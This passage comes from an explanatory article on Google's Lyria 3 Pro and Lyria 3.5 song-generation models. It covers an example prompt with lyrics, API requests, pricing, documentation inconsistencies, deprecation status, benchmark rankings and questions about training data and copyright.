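[0:50 - 1:10] Verse 2: Accordion stops, drums continue softly. Intensity: 4/10
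[1:10 - 1:30] Chorus: Accordion returns, backing singers join. Intensity: 7/10
[1:30 - 1:50] Bridge: Voice and guitar only. Intensity: 2/10
[1:50 - 2:20] Chorus: All instruments and backing singers. Intensity: 9/10
[2:20 - 2:30] Outro: Guitar alone, ending on a held chord. Intensity: 1/10

Lyrics:

[Verse 1]
The café stacks its chairs away,
The harbour lamps come on in rows.
I missed the boat at five today,
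I'll catch the last before it goes.

[Chorus]
Leave the porch light burning,
I can see it from the bay,
The engine's slow, the tide is turning,
I'm half an hour away.

[Verse 2]
A boy asleep against his bag,
Two nurses sharing bread and tea,
The deckhand folds the evening flag,
And no one talks as much as me.

[Chorus]
Leave the porch light burning (burning),
I can see it from the bay,
The engine's slow, the tide is turning (turning),
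I'm half an hour away.

[Bridge]
I used to count the minutes down,
I used to curse the wind and rain,
But halfway out between two towns
I'd gladly ride it back again.

[Chorus]
Leave the porch light burning (burning),
I can see it from the bay,
The engine's slow, the tide is turning (turning),
I'm half an hour away,
The engine's slow, the tide is turning (turning),
I'm half an hour away.
```

The four opening lines apply to the whole song. They set the genre, mood and subject; the tempo, rhythm, key and length; the instruments; and the singer and language. Each timestamped line then covers one section:

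| Section | Seconds | Bars | Lines of lyrics | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro | 10 | 4 | 0 | A quiet opening before the singing starts |
| Verse 1 | 20 | 8 | 4 | Vocals from 0:10, with a light accompaniment |
| First chorus | 20 | 8 | 4 | A fuller sound, as two more instruments enter |
| Verse 2 | 20 | 8 | 4 | A calmer passage that keeps the drums going |
| Second chorus | 20 | 8 | 4 | The same words, with echoes from the backing singers |
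| Bridge | 20 | 8 | 4 | New words and a sudden drop in volume |
| Last chorus | 30 | 12 | 6 | The loudest passage, with the last two lines repeated |
| Outro | 10 | 4 | 0 | A return to the guitar of the opening |
| **Total** | **150** | **60** | **26** | |

A bar is a group of beats, here four, so at a tempo of 96 BPM each bar lasts 4 × 60 / 96 = 2.5 seconds, and every section contains a whole number of bars. Each line of lyrics has two bars, or five seconds. Doubling the words in a 20-second verse would probably rush the singing or make the section run too long.

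The tags under "Lyrics:" assign the words to the sections in order. The intro and outro have no lyrics because the guitar plays alone in both. In composer mode, a user could enter the same plan as eight separate sections.

### Length, variation and revision

A user can request a song length in the prompt, but the model may not match it. Google says Lyria 3 Pro's songs last "a couple of minutes" and that the prompt can influence the exact duration. Results also vary between requests with the same prompt.

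This variation makes a second limit more important. Music generation through the API is single-turn, so a user cannot revise a finished track with further prompts. If the accordion in the ferry song is too loud, the user has to change the prompt and generate a new song, which may have a different melody or voice.

Google recommends testing ideas on the faster Lyria 3 Clip before generating a full song. This is a sensible way to try out a genre, a voice or a combination of instruments. But users cannot test the structure of a long song in a 30-second clip, and Lyria 3 Pro will not continue the clip, since each request starts afresh.

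ProducerAI suits gradual work better because users can keep a song and ask for changes to it. In the March launch post, Google presented it as a way for artists, producers and songwriters to "iterate on comprehensive songs". Editing functions added in April and May let users replace one passage and keep the rest.

Google has not explained how the service does this with a model that is single-turn in the API. One possibility is inpainting, in which a diffusion model regenerates a selected part while the surrounding audio stays fixed.

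### Which controls came with Lyria 3.5?

Google had documented most of these controls before Lyria 3.5 appeared. The March launch posts cover named sections, tempo, timed lyrics, image input and both AI Studio modes. By 7 April, Nguyen and Chinoy had also described the ten-image limit and PDF input, and given detailed advice on voices. The developer guide for Lyria 3 Pro also covers section tags, exact tempos and user-written lyrics.

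Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* repeats nearly all of that guide with the new model's name, including the prompting advice, the ten-image limit and the lack of revision through further prompts. Google claims that the new model makes tempo and duration easier to control, but the guide still describes length as something the prompt can only influence. *Google Lyria*, a help page from Scenario, which offers the model on its own platform, reports that songs in the company's tests came within seconds of the requested length.

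The clearest additions are in Google's apps. New menus in the Gemini app let users choose the genre, vocals and track length instead of writing them into the prompt. The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections* describes a Flow Music feature called "Selective Section Painting", which changes chosen parts of a track or expands a short melody into a full song. The ability to change chosen parts closely resembles the section editing that Google added in May, when Flow Music still ran on Lyria 3 Pro. The Decoder also reports that users can adjust the tempo and duration of individual elements, such as vocals, drums and bass.

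## What did developers and businesses get, and at what price?

From 25 March 2026, developers could build Lyria 3 Pro into their own software for $0.08 per song. Google released it as a public preview, together with Lyria 3 Clip, which makes 30-second clips for $0.04 each. Developers could try both models in Google AI Studio and use them through the Gemini API or Vertex AI.

### Which model for which job?

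Google recommended Lyria 3 Pro for finished songs and Lyria 3 Clip for prototypes, background loops and social media posts. A game studio might use Clip for a menu loop and Pro for a title song with verses and a chorus. Both models can generate vocals and accept images, so the choice depends mostly on length and speed.

The models go by several names, which can be confusing. In the API, they are `lyria-3-pro-preview` and `lyria-3-clip-preview`. The AI Studio menu lists them as "Lyria 3 Pro (Full Song)" and "Lyria 3 (30s)". Gupta and Miyara, writing for Google Cloud customers, call the short model just "Lyria 3".

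With Pro or Clip, a program sends one request and receives one finished recording. Lyria RealTime, the streaming model from 2025, instead keeps a two-way connection open and continues sending music while the user changes the instructions, as Google's *Real-time music generation using Lyria RealTime* explains. This model makes only instrumental music.

| Model | What the program receives | Suitable use |
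|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 Pro | One song of up to about three minutes, with lyrics | A theme song or a full video soundtrack |
| Lyria 3 Clip | One 30-second clip, with lyrics | A short social media post, or a test of a style |
| Lyria RealTime | A continuous stream of instrumental music | A live performance, or a game whose music follows the action |

The choice of platform depends more on the customer than on the music. AI Studio lets developers test prompts without writing code, although Lyria requires a paid API key there. The Gemini API suits individual developers and small companies. Google aimed the Vertex AI version at businesses that need audio "at scale", such as game companies and video platforms. They could also use the models without writing code in Vertex AI Media Studio.

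Google's enterprise service generally adds dedicated support, stronger security and compliance features, reserved computing capacity and volume discounts. Google does not specify which of these apply to Lyria.

### One request, step by step

The body of a request to the Gemini API can be very short. This one asks for a song based on a text prompt and a photograph:

```
{
  "model": "lyria-3-pro-preview",
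  "input": [
    {"type": "text",
     "text": "A wistful folk-pop song about the last ferry home, 2 minutes 30 seconds."},
    {"type": "image",
     "mime_type": "image/png",
     "data": "(the encoded photograph)"}
  ]
}
```

The exchange has five steps:

1. **The program names the model.** Changing this one line to `lyria-3-clip-preview` would produce a 30-second clip instead, at half the price.
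2. **It adds the prompt.** All the musical instructions go here, including any section tags, timestamps and lyrics.
3. **It adds up to ten images, if the developer wants them.** The program converts each image to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text characters. A request without images can contain the prompt alone.
4. **It sends the request with an API key.** The key identifies the developer's account, which Google then bills.
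5. **It reads the response.** Google returns a series of steps containing blocks of text and audio. The text blocks hold the lyrics or a description of the song's structure, and the audio block holds the recording, again in base64. The program decodes the recording and saves it as a file.

Google's software libraries offer shortcuts for the last step, so a program can get the audio or text without searching through the blocks. Google warns that the shortcuts may miss parts of a complicated response.

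The response format changed during the preview. In its API release notes, Google (2026) announced on 6 May that the Interactions API, which this example uses, would switch to a new format by default on 26 May. Google planned to remove the old format on 8 June, so developers had about a month to update programs that read it.

### Technical limits

According to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* (2026), a request can contain up to 131,072 text tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and at a typical three-quarters of a word per token, the limit is close to 100,000 English words. That is far more than a full set of lyrics with detailed instructions needs. Google's *Lyria 3 Clip Preview* (2026) gives the same limit for Lyria 3 Clip, which makes shorter pieces.

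The standard output is an MP3 file, a compressed format that nearly every device can play. Google's developer guide says Lyria 3 Pro can also return WAV, an uncompressed format that audio editors often prefer. But the guide's sample code for this option requests only "audio" without specifying WAV, so developers have to work out the correct setting.

WAV files are also much larger. At 44.1 kHz and the common depth of 16 bits per sample, a three-minute stereo song takes up about 32 megabytes. Base64 encoding increases this by a third, to about 42 megabytes.

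Lyria 3 Pro lacks several features that Google offers with other models in the API:

- **Batch processing** lets a developer submit many requests together and wait longer for the results. Google charges half price for this on many of its other models.
- **Caching** stores material that a program sends repeatedly, so that each new request costs less. Lyria users lose little here, because Google charges by the song and not by the length of the prompt.
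- **Function calling** lets a model ask the developer's program to do something, such as look up the weather. A program that wants the weather in a song has to find it first and put it in the prompt.
- **Structured outputs** let a developer fix the exact format of a response. Without them, a program has to cope with text blocks that may contain either lyrics or a structural description.

Lyria 3 Pro can't search the web or open links in a prompt, so a prompt for a song about yesterday's football match has to include the result.

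### How much does a song cost?

As of May 2026, Google's price page lists Lyria 3 Pro at $0.08 per request and Lyria 3 Clip at $0.04, with no free API tier for either model. A general note on the page describes AI Studio as free to use, but Lyria appears to be an exception because it requires a paid key, according to Google's launch post.

A thousand songs therefore cost $80, and a thousand clips cost $40. The price of a song does not depend on its length, so the cost per minute falls as the song gets longer:

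| Output | Price each | Price of 1,000 | Music in 1,000 | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second clip | $0.04 | $40 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $0.080 |
| One-minute song | $0.08 | $80 | 16 hours 40 minutes | $0.080 |
| Two-minute song | $0.08 | $80 | 33 hours 20 minutes | $0.040 |
| Three-minute song | $0.08 | $80 | 50 hours | $0.027 |

Clips cost twice as much per minute as two-minute songs and three times as much as three-minute ones. A company that needs an hour of background music would pay $1.60 for 20 three-minute songs, or $4.80 for 120 clips.

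Users cannot revise a song through the API, so each new attempt costs another $0.08. A developer who keeps one song in five pays $0.40 for each song kept.

Google advises developers to test prompts on Clip first, but this saves less money than they might expect. Five test clips and one full song cost $0.28, while six full songs cost $0.48 and give the developer six finished versions to choose from. Clip's speed is probably a better reason to follow the advice than its price.

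Lyria was cheap compared with Google's other media models. In May, a minute of standard Veo 3.1 video with sound cost $24 at the normal resolution, about 900 times as much as a minute of a three-minute Lyria song. An image from the standard version of Google's Imagen 4 cost $0.04, the same as a Lyria clip.

Speech is the closest comparison. Google charged $20 per million audio tokens for its Gemini 3.1 Flash speech model, which uses 25 tokens per second of speech. A minute of speech therefore used 1,500 tokens and cost $0.03, slightly more than the per-minute price of a three-minute song with singing and a full band.

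Google does not use paying customers' content to improve its products, according to the price page. Developers could cap each project's spending, an option Google had added two weeks before the Lyria launch. A cap is useful for an app that generates songs automatically, because a programming error could trigger thousands of requests.

The figures above apply to the Gemini API. Google publishes separate prices for its cloud platform and warns that they may differ. At $80 per thousand songs, generation costs are a small obstacle even for someone who wants to flood streaming services with music.

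### Where Google's own pages disagree

Google lists Lyria 3 Pro's sample rate as 48 kHz on its model page and in the 25 March release note, but as 44.1 kHz in the developer guide.

The lower figure, 44.1 kHz, is more likely to be right, at least for recent output. The model page dates from March, while the June version of the guide still listed that figure, and Google gives the same one for Lyria 3.5. Google may have corrected the guide without updating the model page, or it may have changed the output after launch. Developers can check the sample rate in the properties of a generated file.

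Few listeners would notice the difference, because human hearing stops at around 20 kHz and a recording can capture frequencies up to half its sample rate, which is 22.05 kHz at the lower rate and 24 kHz at the higher one. The difference matters more for video, where 48 kHz is the usual standard and editing software may need to convert a 44.1 kHz file.

Google's descriptions of song length also vary. The launch post for developers gives "approximately three minutes", the guide gives "a couple of minutes", and Google Cloud (2026) gives 184 seconds (3 minutes 4 seconds) in its release note.

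These descriptions are compatible if 184 seconds is the maximum and many songs are shorter. Two minutes is the safer assumption for budgeting, which makes the cost $0.04 per minute.

The documentation also contains mistakes. For example, the Lyria 3 Pro model page lists the model code as `lyria-3-clip-preview`. A developer who copied that code would get 30-second clips and might conclude that Lyria 3 Pro could not make longer songs.

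### Can businesses sell what they make?

Google DeepMind's Lyria 3 page on Google Cloud states that customers may use the preview "for production or commercial purposes" and may share the output with third parties. An advertising agency could therefore put a Lyria song in a client's campaign without waiting for the final release. Companies often avoid preview software in commercial products because the terms prohibit it or the software is unreliable, and Google's terms remove the first of these obstacles.

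Customers may also use the service to process personal data under Google Cloud's data processing agreement. For example, an app could put a user's name in a birthday song.

The terms offer much less certainty about the service itself. In the notice, Google does not promise a level of reliability, a date for general release or a minimum period of availability. It warns on the price page that preview models may change before they become stable and may have tighter limits on the number of requests. If a company sells songs on demand, the same prompts could produce different music a month later, or the limits could prevent it from serving all its customers at busy times.

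A song that customers have permission to use commercially could still infringe other people's rights. Gupta and Miyara write that Google checks outputs against existing content, but customers must still follow its policies against violating intellectual property and privacy rights.

### Demo apps and business customers

Google published four demonstration apps with the API. One of them, *Background music for Videos*, uses Gemini 3 Flash to write a prompt that Lyria turns into an instrumental soundtrack for an uploaded video.

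*Alarm Clock* wakes the user every morning with a new song whose lyrics cover the date, the weather and the events in the user's calendar. At API prices, a daily clip would cost $14.60 a year and a daily full song $29.20, so a company could offer such an app for a small subscription. The other two demos are *Lyria Studio* and *Lyria Rhythm*, which Google's launch post lists without a description.

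Google Cloud named two business customers in April. Artlist, which licenses music and other material to video makers, planned to combine Lyria 3 with the work of its own music experts. Freepik, known for stock images and design tools, praised the amount of control and said users needed fewer attempts to get what they wanted.

Both statements appeared in Google's own announcement and contain no figures for usage, cost or quality. They are good evidence that the two companies worked with the model, but weak evidence that it outperformed its competitors.

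A third company added Lyria in July. PPC Land's *Google's Lyria 3.5 puts full-length AI songs in Gemini and the API* (2026) reports that Typeface, which makes marketing software, built Lyria into a video production tool. The tool detects a video's length and tone and generates a matching soundtrack. PPC Land does not specify which Lyria model Typeface used.

### What happened to Lyria 3 Pro in the API?

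Google introduced Lyria 3.5 to developers on 3 September 2026 and changed its plans within a day. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation, shows that Google first added previews of two models, Lyria 3.5 Pro and Lyria 3.5 Clip, at the same prices as the models they were meant to replace. In the documentation, Google described Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3 Clip as the previous generation and directed their users to the new versions.

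About 16 hours later, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google had replaced both new pages with a single model, `lyria-3.5`, for full songs at $0.08 each. For short clips, Google again recommended Lyria 3 Clip, which it had been about to replace. Google has not explained the change.

The status of Lyria 3.5 is also unclear. The October version of Google's release notes describes it as "generally available", which would make it the first song model in the Lyria 3 family to leave preview. But PPC Land reports that the notes initially called it a public preview, and Google DeepMind's model page from September also uses that label. Google probably promoted the model or corrected the notes after launch, since the October version is more recent and the name `lyria-3.5` no longer includes "preview".

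Most developers could switch to the new model with little work. It costs the same as Lyria 3 Pro, accepts the same kinds of input and has the same token limit, so existing programs mainly needed a new model name. Developers still had to retest their prompts, because the same prompt will produce different results in the new model.

The Java examples in Google's guide for the new model use the name `lyria-3-generate-001`, which does not appear in the guide's list of models. Developers are better off copying the name from the list.

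Google does not appear to have set a shutdown date for Lyria 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines deprecation as the announcement that Google will stop supporting a model, and shutdown as the point when the model stops working. Google's release notes up to 13 October announce neither for `lyria-3-pro-preview`. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the notes, shows neither between 27 October and 3 December, although Google retired or redirected several other models in those weeks.

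On 24 November, Google's cloud documentation still listed Lyria 3 Pro as a preview, with its original release date. By then, the former Vertex AI documentation was part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's newer name for its business AI service. Google DeepMind's page referred readers to a Vertex AI price list in July but used the new name in November. Companies looking for Lyria on Vertex AI may therefore need to search under both names.

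Lyria 3 Pro may therefore still work for developers who never switched, but Google may give them little warning before shutting it down. Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a language model, on 26 February 2026 and carried it out 11 days later, on 9 March. It gave 18 days' notice for another preview model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A company that still depends on Lyria 3 Pro would be wise to test Lyria 3.5 before Google sets a shutdown date.

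## How good is the music?

Lyria 3 Pro is sixth out of 13 models in the newest blind listening ranking of AI songs with vocals. It is clearly behind the latest models from Suno and about level with its successor, Lyria 3.5. Google has published no scores for Lyria 3 Pro, so most of the useful evidence comes from outside the company.

### What Google has reported

According to the Lyria 3 model card, Google DeepMind worked with music experts to test how well the model represents genres, moods, instruments and other concepts, including ones unlike its training data. The tests used human judges and software to assess musical quality, vocal quality, audio fidelity (how clean and clear the sound is) and how closely the music follows the prompt.

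The card gives results for only two of these. Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity, and "with lyrics" it followed simple and complex instructions more accurately. Google gives no scores, number of listeners or margin of error for either result. It is also unclear what Google compared in the second, because Google Cloud describes Lyria 2's output as instrumental. The card mentions tests against several other music models but names only Lyria 2.

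Google updated the card in March but added no separate results for Lyria 3 Pro. The published findings therefore date from when Lyria 3 made only 30-second tracks. They can't support the main claim for Lyria 3 Pro, that it is better at composing a whole song. Google Cloud also promises business customers "structural coherence", again without figures.

### Blind listening: songs with vocals

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the most informative outside test. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, an evaluator hears two tracks that different models made from the same prompt, and picks the better one before learning which models made them. The company adjusts all tracks to a similar loudness, since a louder track can seem better, and converts them to the same file format.

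A statistical method called Bradley-Terry then turns the votes into ratings. It looks for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most likely. Artificial Analysis presents the results on a scale like the Elo scale used in chess, where the expected chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated one about 64%.

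The ratings below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, which uses a statistical method the company introduced in October 2026. The formula gives the values in the last column, assuming the standard Elo scale.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Plausible ranks | Expected share of votes against Lyria 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suno v6 | 1144 | 1–2 | 63% |
| 2 | Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1–2 | 62% |
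| 3 | Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 3 | 58% |
| 4 | Mureka V9 | 1063 | 4–5 | 52% |
| 5 | Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 4–6 | 50% |
| 6 | Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 4–6 | – |
| 7 | Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 7–9 | 45% |
| 8 | Eleven Music v2 | 1002 | 7–12 | 43% |
| 9 | MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 7–12 | 43% |

Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of ±18 points, except MiniMax Music 3.0's, which Artificial Analysis fixes at 1000 as the reference point. Lyria 3 Pro's rating is based on 3,158 samples, presumably the comparisons that included it.

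Lyria 3 Pro ranks close to Lyria 3.5 and Mureka V9, from another AI music service. It has a small but fairly secure lead over the models from ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, and MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. Suno has a larger lead over Lyria 3 Pro, but even Suno v6 would lose more than a third of their comparisons.

Suno released its v6 models in September, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), and v6-mini is the free version. On this evidence, Suno is a better first choice than Gemini for people who want the best free song with vocals.

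Lyria 3 Pro may rank slightly higher than it should because the ranking omits Suno V5 and V5.5, which were both ahead of it on an earlier instrumental ranking. The ranking also omits Udio.

### What a vote can miss

Artificial Analysis asks models for tracks of about three minutes, but evaluators can vote after hearing ten seconds of each. Ten seconds is enough to notice a harsh voice or a dull opening, but not a chorus that returns with the wrong melody or a song that repeats itself for two minutes. Some evaluators may listen for much longer, but the company does not publish listening times.

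The test also leaves out much of what Lyria 3 Pro lets users control. The models write their own lyrics, so the votes do not measure how well they sing a user's words. User-submitted prompts are 25 to 200 characters long, which is too short for a detailed plan with sections and timestamps.

Each model makes one track per prompt, so the ratings reflect its typical output. A user who generates five songs and keeps the best should get better results. The comparisons include only AI tracks, so a high rating does not mean the music is as good as a human recording.

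Artificial Analysis excludes public votes from its ratings. This makes the ratings harder to manipulate, but readers have to rely on the company's private evaluators, about whom they know little. The confidence intervals account for the chance that a limited number of votes gives a misleading average, but not for any difference in taste between these evaluators and ordinary listeners.

### Is Lyria 3.5 better?

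Google claimed that Lyria 3.5 improved melodies, lyrics and vocals. The vocal ranking gives little support for this, because Lyria 3.5 leads Lyria 3 Pro by only three points.

A real difference could still exist. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 25 points either way, so Lyria 3.5 would win between 47% and 54% of comparisons with its predecessor. A large improvement in overall appeal is therefore unlikely, but the model could be better at things the test does not cover, such as following a requested tempo or length.

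Lyria 3.5 scored slightly lower than Lyria 3 Pro on instrumental music, with 1085 points against 1102 on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, an earlier ranking based on votes from the site's users. The intervals of 14 and 13 points overlap, so this is weak evidence of a decline and no evidence of progress. The improvements Google lists for vocals and lyrics would not help with instrumental music.

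### Is Lyria 3 Pro weaker at vocals?

On that earlier instrumental ranking, Lyria 3 Pro was sixth:

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mureka V9 | 1177 | ±17 |
| 2 | Suno V5.5 | 1171 | ±15 |
| 3 | Mureka V8 | 1143 | ±13 |
| 4 | Suno V5 | 1137 | ±14 |
| 5 | StepAudio 3 Music | 1113 | ±14 |
| 6 | Lyria 3 Pro | 1102 | ±13 |
| 7 | Lyria 3.5 | 1085 | ±14 |
| 15 | Lyria 2 | 1000 | fixed |

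This is the best independent evidence that the Lyria family has improved. A 102-point gap means listeners would choose Lyria 3 Pro over Lyria 2 in about 64% of comparisons. However, the ranking does not include Suno v6 or Mureka V9.5, so the top places are probably out of date.

Comparing scores across the two rankings doesn't show that Lyria 3 Pro is better at instrumentals. rgb.ir's *Lyria 3 Pro, the Google API music model*, a reference page whose sources date from August, makes that comparison and draws that conclusion, reporting a vocal score 35 points below the instrumental one. It doesn't name the rankings, but they were probably earlier versions of these two.

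The subtraction is a mistake because voters never compare vocal tracks with instrumentals, so the two scales have no common reference point. In the rankings above, a score of 1000 means as good as MiniMax Music 3.0 for vocals, but as good as Lyria 2 for instrumentals.

A fairer method is to measure Lyria 3 Pro's lead over the same rivals in each ranking:

| Rival | Lyria 3 Pro's lead, instrumental | Lyria 3 Pro's lead, vocal |
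|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 | −75 | −15 |
| Eleven Music v2 | +52 | +46 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | +39 | +50 |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | +67 | +58 |
| Eleven Music | +100 | +49 |
| **Average** | **+37** | **+38** |

The averages are almost identical, so this comparison gives no reason to think Lyria 3 Pro is weaker at vocals than its competitors. However, five rivals are a small sample, and the two rankings used different voters.

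### Expert listeners

A single vote combines everything a listener likes or dislikes about a song, but expert panels can rate each quality separately. In *SongCraft* (2026), music professionals heard complete songs and scored each from 1 to 5 on six criteria: overall quality, the appeal of the vocal melody, the fit between voice and instruments, sound quality, accuracy of the lyrics and match to the description. Because the panel hears whole songs, this kind of test is better suited to judging structure.

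Scores for short clips may not apply to longer songs. A version of the open model ACE-Step that made 90-second songs scored higher than its 30-second version on melody and on the fit between voice and instruments, but lower on lyrics. Lyria 3 Pro could differ from the 30-second Lyria 3 in similar ways.

Each research team that uses an expert panel chooses its own songs, questions and judges, so scores from two papers are rarely comparable. *Music Arena* (2025) argues that live voting is more consistent because the same pool of voters judges every model by the same procedure. The paper describes a separate voting platform that shares its name with Artificial Analysis' arena, and it has no result for Lyria 3, which was released later.

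*YuE2* (2026) reports 4,439 paired comparisons on 192 prompts, made by online volunteers and 62 paid experts with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research. Participants had to listen to at least 30 seconds of each song, three times the minimum at Artificial Analysis. They compared YuE2 with models from Suno and Mureka, but not with Lyria.

The study still helps interpret Lyria's results because it tested some of the same rivals and compared the experts' preferences with an automatic score. The developers generated eight songs per prompt with YuE2 and chose one, mainly by its musicality score from SongBench, software that predicts how experts would rate a song. The chosen songs averaged 6.96 out of 10 across SongBench's seven scores.

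| Suno version | Average SongBench score | Experts preferring Suno | Experts preferring YuE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | 6.70 | 30.5% | 57.3% |
| v5 | 6.87 | about 40% | about 40% |
| v6 | 6.56 | 59.3% | 31.6% |

The remaining responses were ties. Suno did better with each new version when experts compared it with YuE2, but SongBench gave the newest version the lowest score of the three. YuE2's high SongBench score is partly a result of choosing its songs by a SongBench score. The experts' preference for Suno v6 matches its first place at Artificial Analysis, which makes that ranking more credible.

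### Automatic measures

Software can score thousands of tracks cheaply, and researchers use several kinds:

- **Match to the prompt:** a model such as CLAP converts text and audio into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.
- **Similarity to real music:** Fréchet Audio Distance compares a whole set of generated tracks with a set of real recordings. The result depends on which recordings the researchers choose, and it does not rate individual songs.
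- **Predicted human ratings:** SongBench and similar models learn from songs that people have already scored.
- **Lyrics:** speech recognition transcribes the singing, and the software counts the differences from the intended words.

*TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea et al., 2026) tested Lyria 3 with measures of the first kind. The researchers took 100 commercially released tracks from several decades and genres and described each by attributes such as genre, mood and tempo. A language model turned the descriptions into prompts. Thirteen systems then each generated 2,000 tracks of 30 seconds, and the researchers removed any vocals before scoring them.

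The combined score gives 40% of the weight to the match between the prompt and the audio, 35% to genre, and 25% to tempo and timbre:

| System | Combined | Prompt match | Genre | Tempo and timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 | 0.634 | 0.460 | 0.665 | 0.868 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.634 | 0.476 | 0.676 | 0.829 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 0.631 | 0.476 | 0.662 | 0.834 |
| Lyria 2 | 0.585 | 0.380 | 0.647 | 0.827 |
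| MusicGen Large, the best open model | 0.541 | 0.288 | 0.645 | 0.802 |

The top three are effectively tied. When Adorni and colleagues repeatedly resampled the reference tracks, the 95% interval for the difference between Lyria 3 and Stable Audio 2.5 ran from 0.012 in favour of one to 0.013 in favour of the other. Lyria 3 beat Lyria 2 by a much larger margin, mostly because its music matched the prompts more closely. This supports Google's claim that the newer model follows instructions better, at least for short instrumentals.

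Lyria 3 was also the cheapest of the four commercial systems, at $0.04 per track, and generated a track in 11.6 seconds on average, compared with 36.4 seconds for Lyria 2. The price and length suggest that the researchers used the model Google sells as Lyria 3 Clip, so we can learn little about Lyria 3 Pro from the test. No one listened to the tracks, so a dull piece in the right genre and at the right tempo could score well. The researchers say they did not design the score to measure a system's overall performance.

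Automatic scores meant to measure quality directly have other problems, including that they disagree with each other. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* uses two such tools to compare five systems. Mureka V9 came last on all three quality scores from AudioBox-Aesthetics (enjoyment, usefulness and production) but first on all seven from SongBench.

Developers also use these tools to build their models, which makes the scores less independent. StepAudio's team used SongBench to select training songs. HeartMuLa's team used a similar tool, SongEval, in training their open model. HeartMuLa then had the highest SongEval average in *YuE2*'s comparison, but it scored well below several rivals on SongBench.

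Such tools also have trouble with small differences. *SongBench* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert preferences on songs by Suno and LeVo, another song generator. When the two songs came from different systems, SongBench and SongEval agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. When both came from the same system, SongEval's accuracy fell to 43% for LeVo and 55% for Suno, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while SongBench's stayed above 60%. An automatic score may distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it is a poor way to choose between two takes of the same song, or perhaps between models as close as Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5.

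### A collaborator's verdict

Google has also promoted Lyria through musicians who worked with it. One is François K, a DJ and producer who took part in its development, according to Music In Africa's *Google unveils Lyria 3 Pro with extended AI music generation capabilities*. He called the progress on Lyria 3 "incredible, especially the fidelity and musicality".

His praise for the fidelity fits Google's own finding on sound quality. But he is not an independent reviewer, and a general compliment in a product announcement is little evidence of how the model compares with Suno or how often its songs fail.

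His description of how he works is more informative. He says he never relies on a single prompt and uses generative tools to refine his own ideas. A producer who works this way can discard weak results and keep a good bass line or vocal phrase, so he may have a much better experience than someone who types one sentence into Gemini and takes the first song it returns.

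## What was the model trained on, and what rights does Google claim?

Google has not named any recording, dataset or licensor behind Lyria 3 or Lyria 3 Pro. In the model card, Google DeepMind says only that it trained Lyria 3 on "audio data" with text captions. In the March launch post, Google claimed that it and YouTube had "a right to use" the training material "under our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law". The Decoder reported at the time that Google would not share more details.

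Google's claim rules out only music that Google itself thinks it had no right to use. The training data could still be a stock library it had paid for, millions of YouTube uploads, or recordings it had copied from the web and believed it could lawfully use.

### How the wording changed

In its February announcement of Lyria 3, Google was vaguer, saying it had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" during training, as 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out music generation for all with Lyria 3* (2026) reported. This is a weaker claim than having a right to every recording.

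A Google representative had already made the stronger claim in February. According to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself*, the representative first gave a Billboard journalist the "mindful" answer about Lyria's training, but when pressed said Google had trained only on music it had a right to use. The March post therefore probably reflects a change in what Google was willing to publish under its own name, not in the training data.

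The February phrase presents partner agreements, like copyright, as something Google had to be careful about, while the March phrase presents them as a source of permission. Both descriptions could be true of the same contract, which might allow some uses of a label's recordings and forbid others.

Google has not said how much of the music each ground covers. One ground could account for nearly all of it.

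### Terms of service

A musician who uploads a song to YouTube grants it a licence under its terms of service. *Google Defends AI Training Rights Through YouTube Terms in Music Copyright Lawsuit* quotes the terms, which describe the licence as "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable" and let YouTube reproduce the content and prepare derivative works in connection with the service and its business. Google says it shares this licence as an affiliate of YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*.

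The licence could cover an enormous amount of music if it extends to AI training, which the musicians suing Google dispute. Google's claim would be weakest for songs uploaded by people who don't own the rights, because they can't license them.

When asked directly, Google declined to comment on whether it used YouTube uploads to train Lyria, O'Brien reports in *Google won’t just admit it’s feeding YouTube creators to its music AI*. The company has been more open about other models. In April 2024, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that the company might use "some portion" of YouTube videos to train models like Gemini. Google later confirmed to CNBC that it used uploads to train both Gemini and Veo, its video model.

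O'Brien concludes that it is safe to assume the same about Lyria. That is a reasonable guess, but record companies supply much of the music on YouTube under separate contracts, so Google might have treated songs differently from other videos. Google's silence slightly supports O'Brien's assumption, since a truthful denial would help its public image and perhaps its defence. But companies often refuse to comment during a lawsuit, whatever the facts are.

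Musicians can't opt out of Lyria's training through their YouTube settings either. In December 2024, YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI models on their videos. It is off by default, and creators can approve particular companies or all of them. The setting does not restrict Google, which relies on YouTube's terms of service for its own use of uploads.

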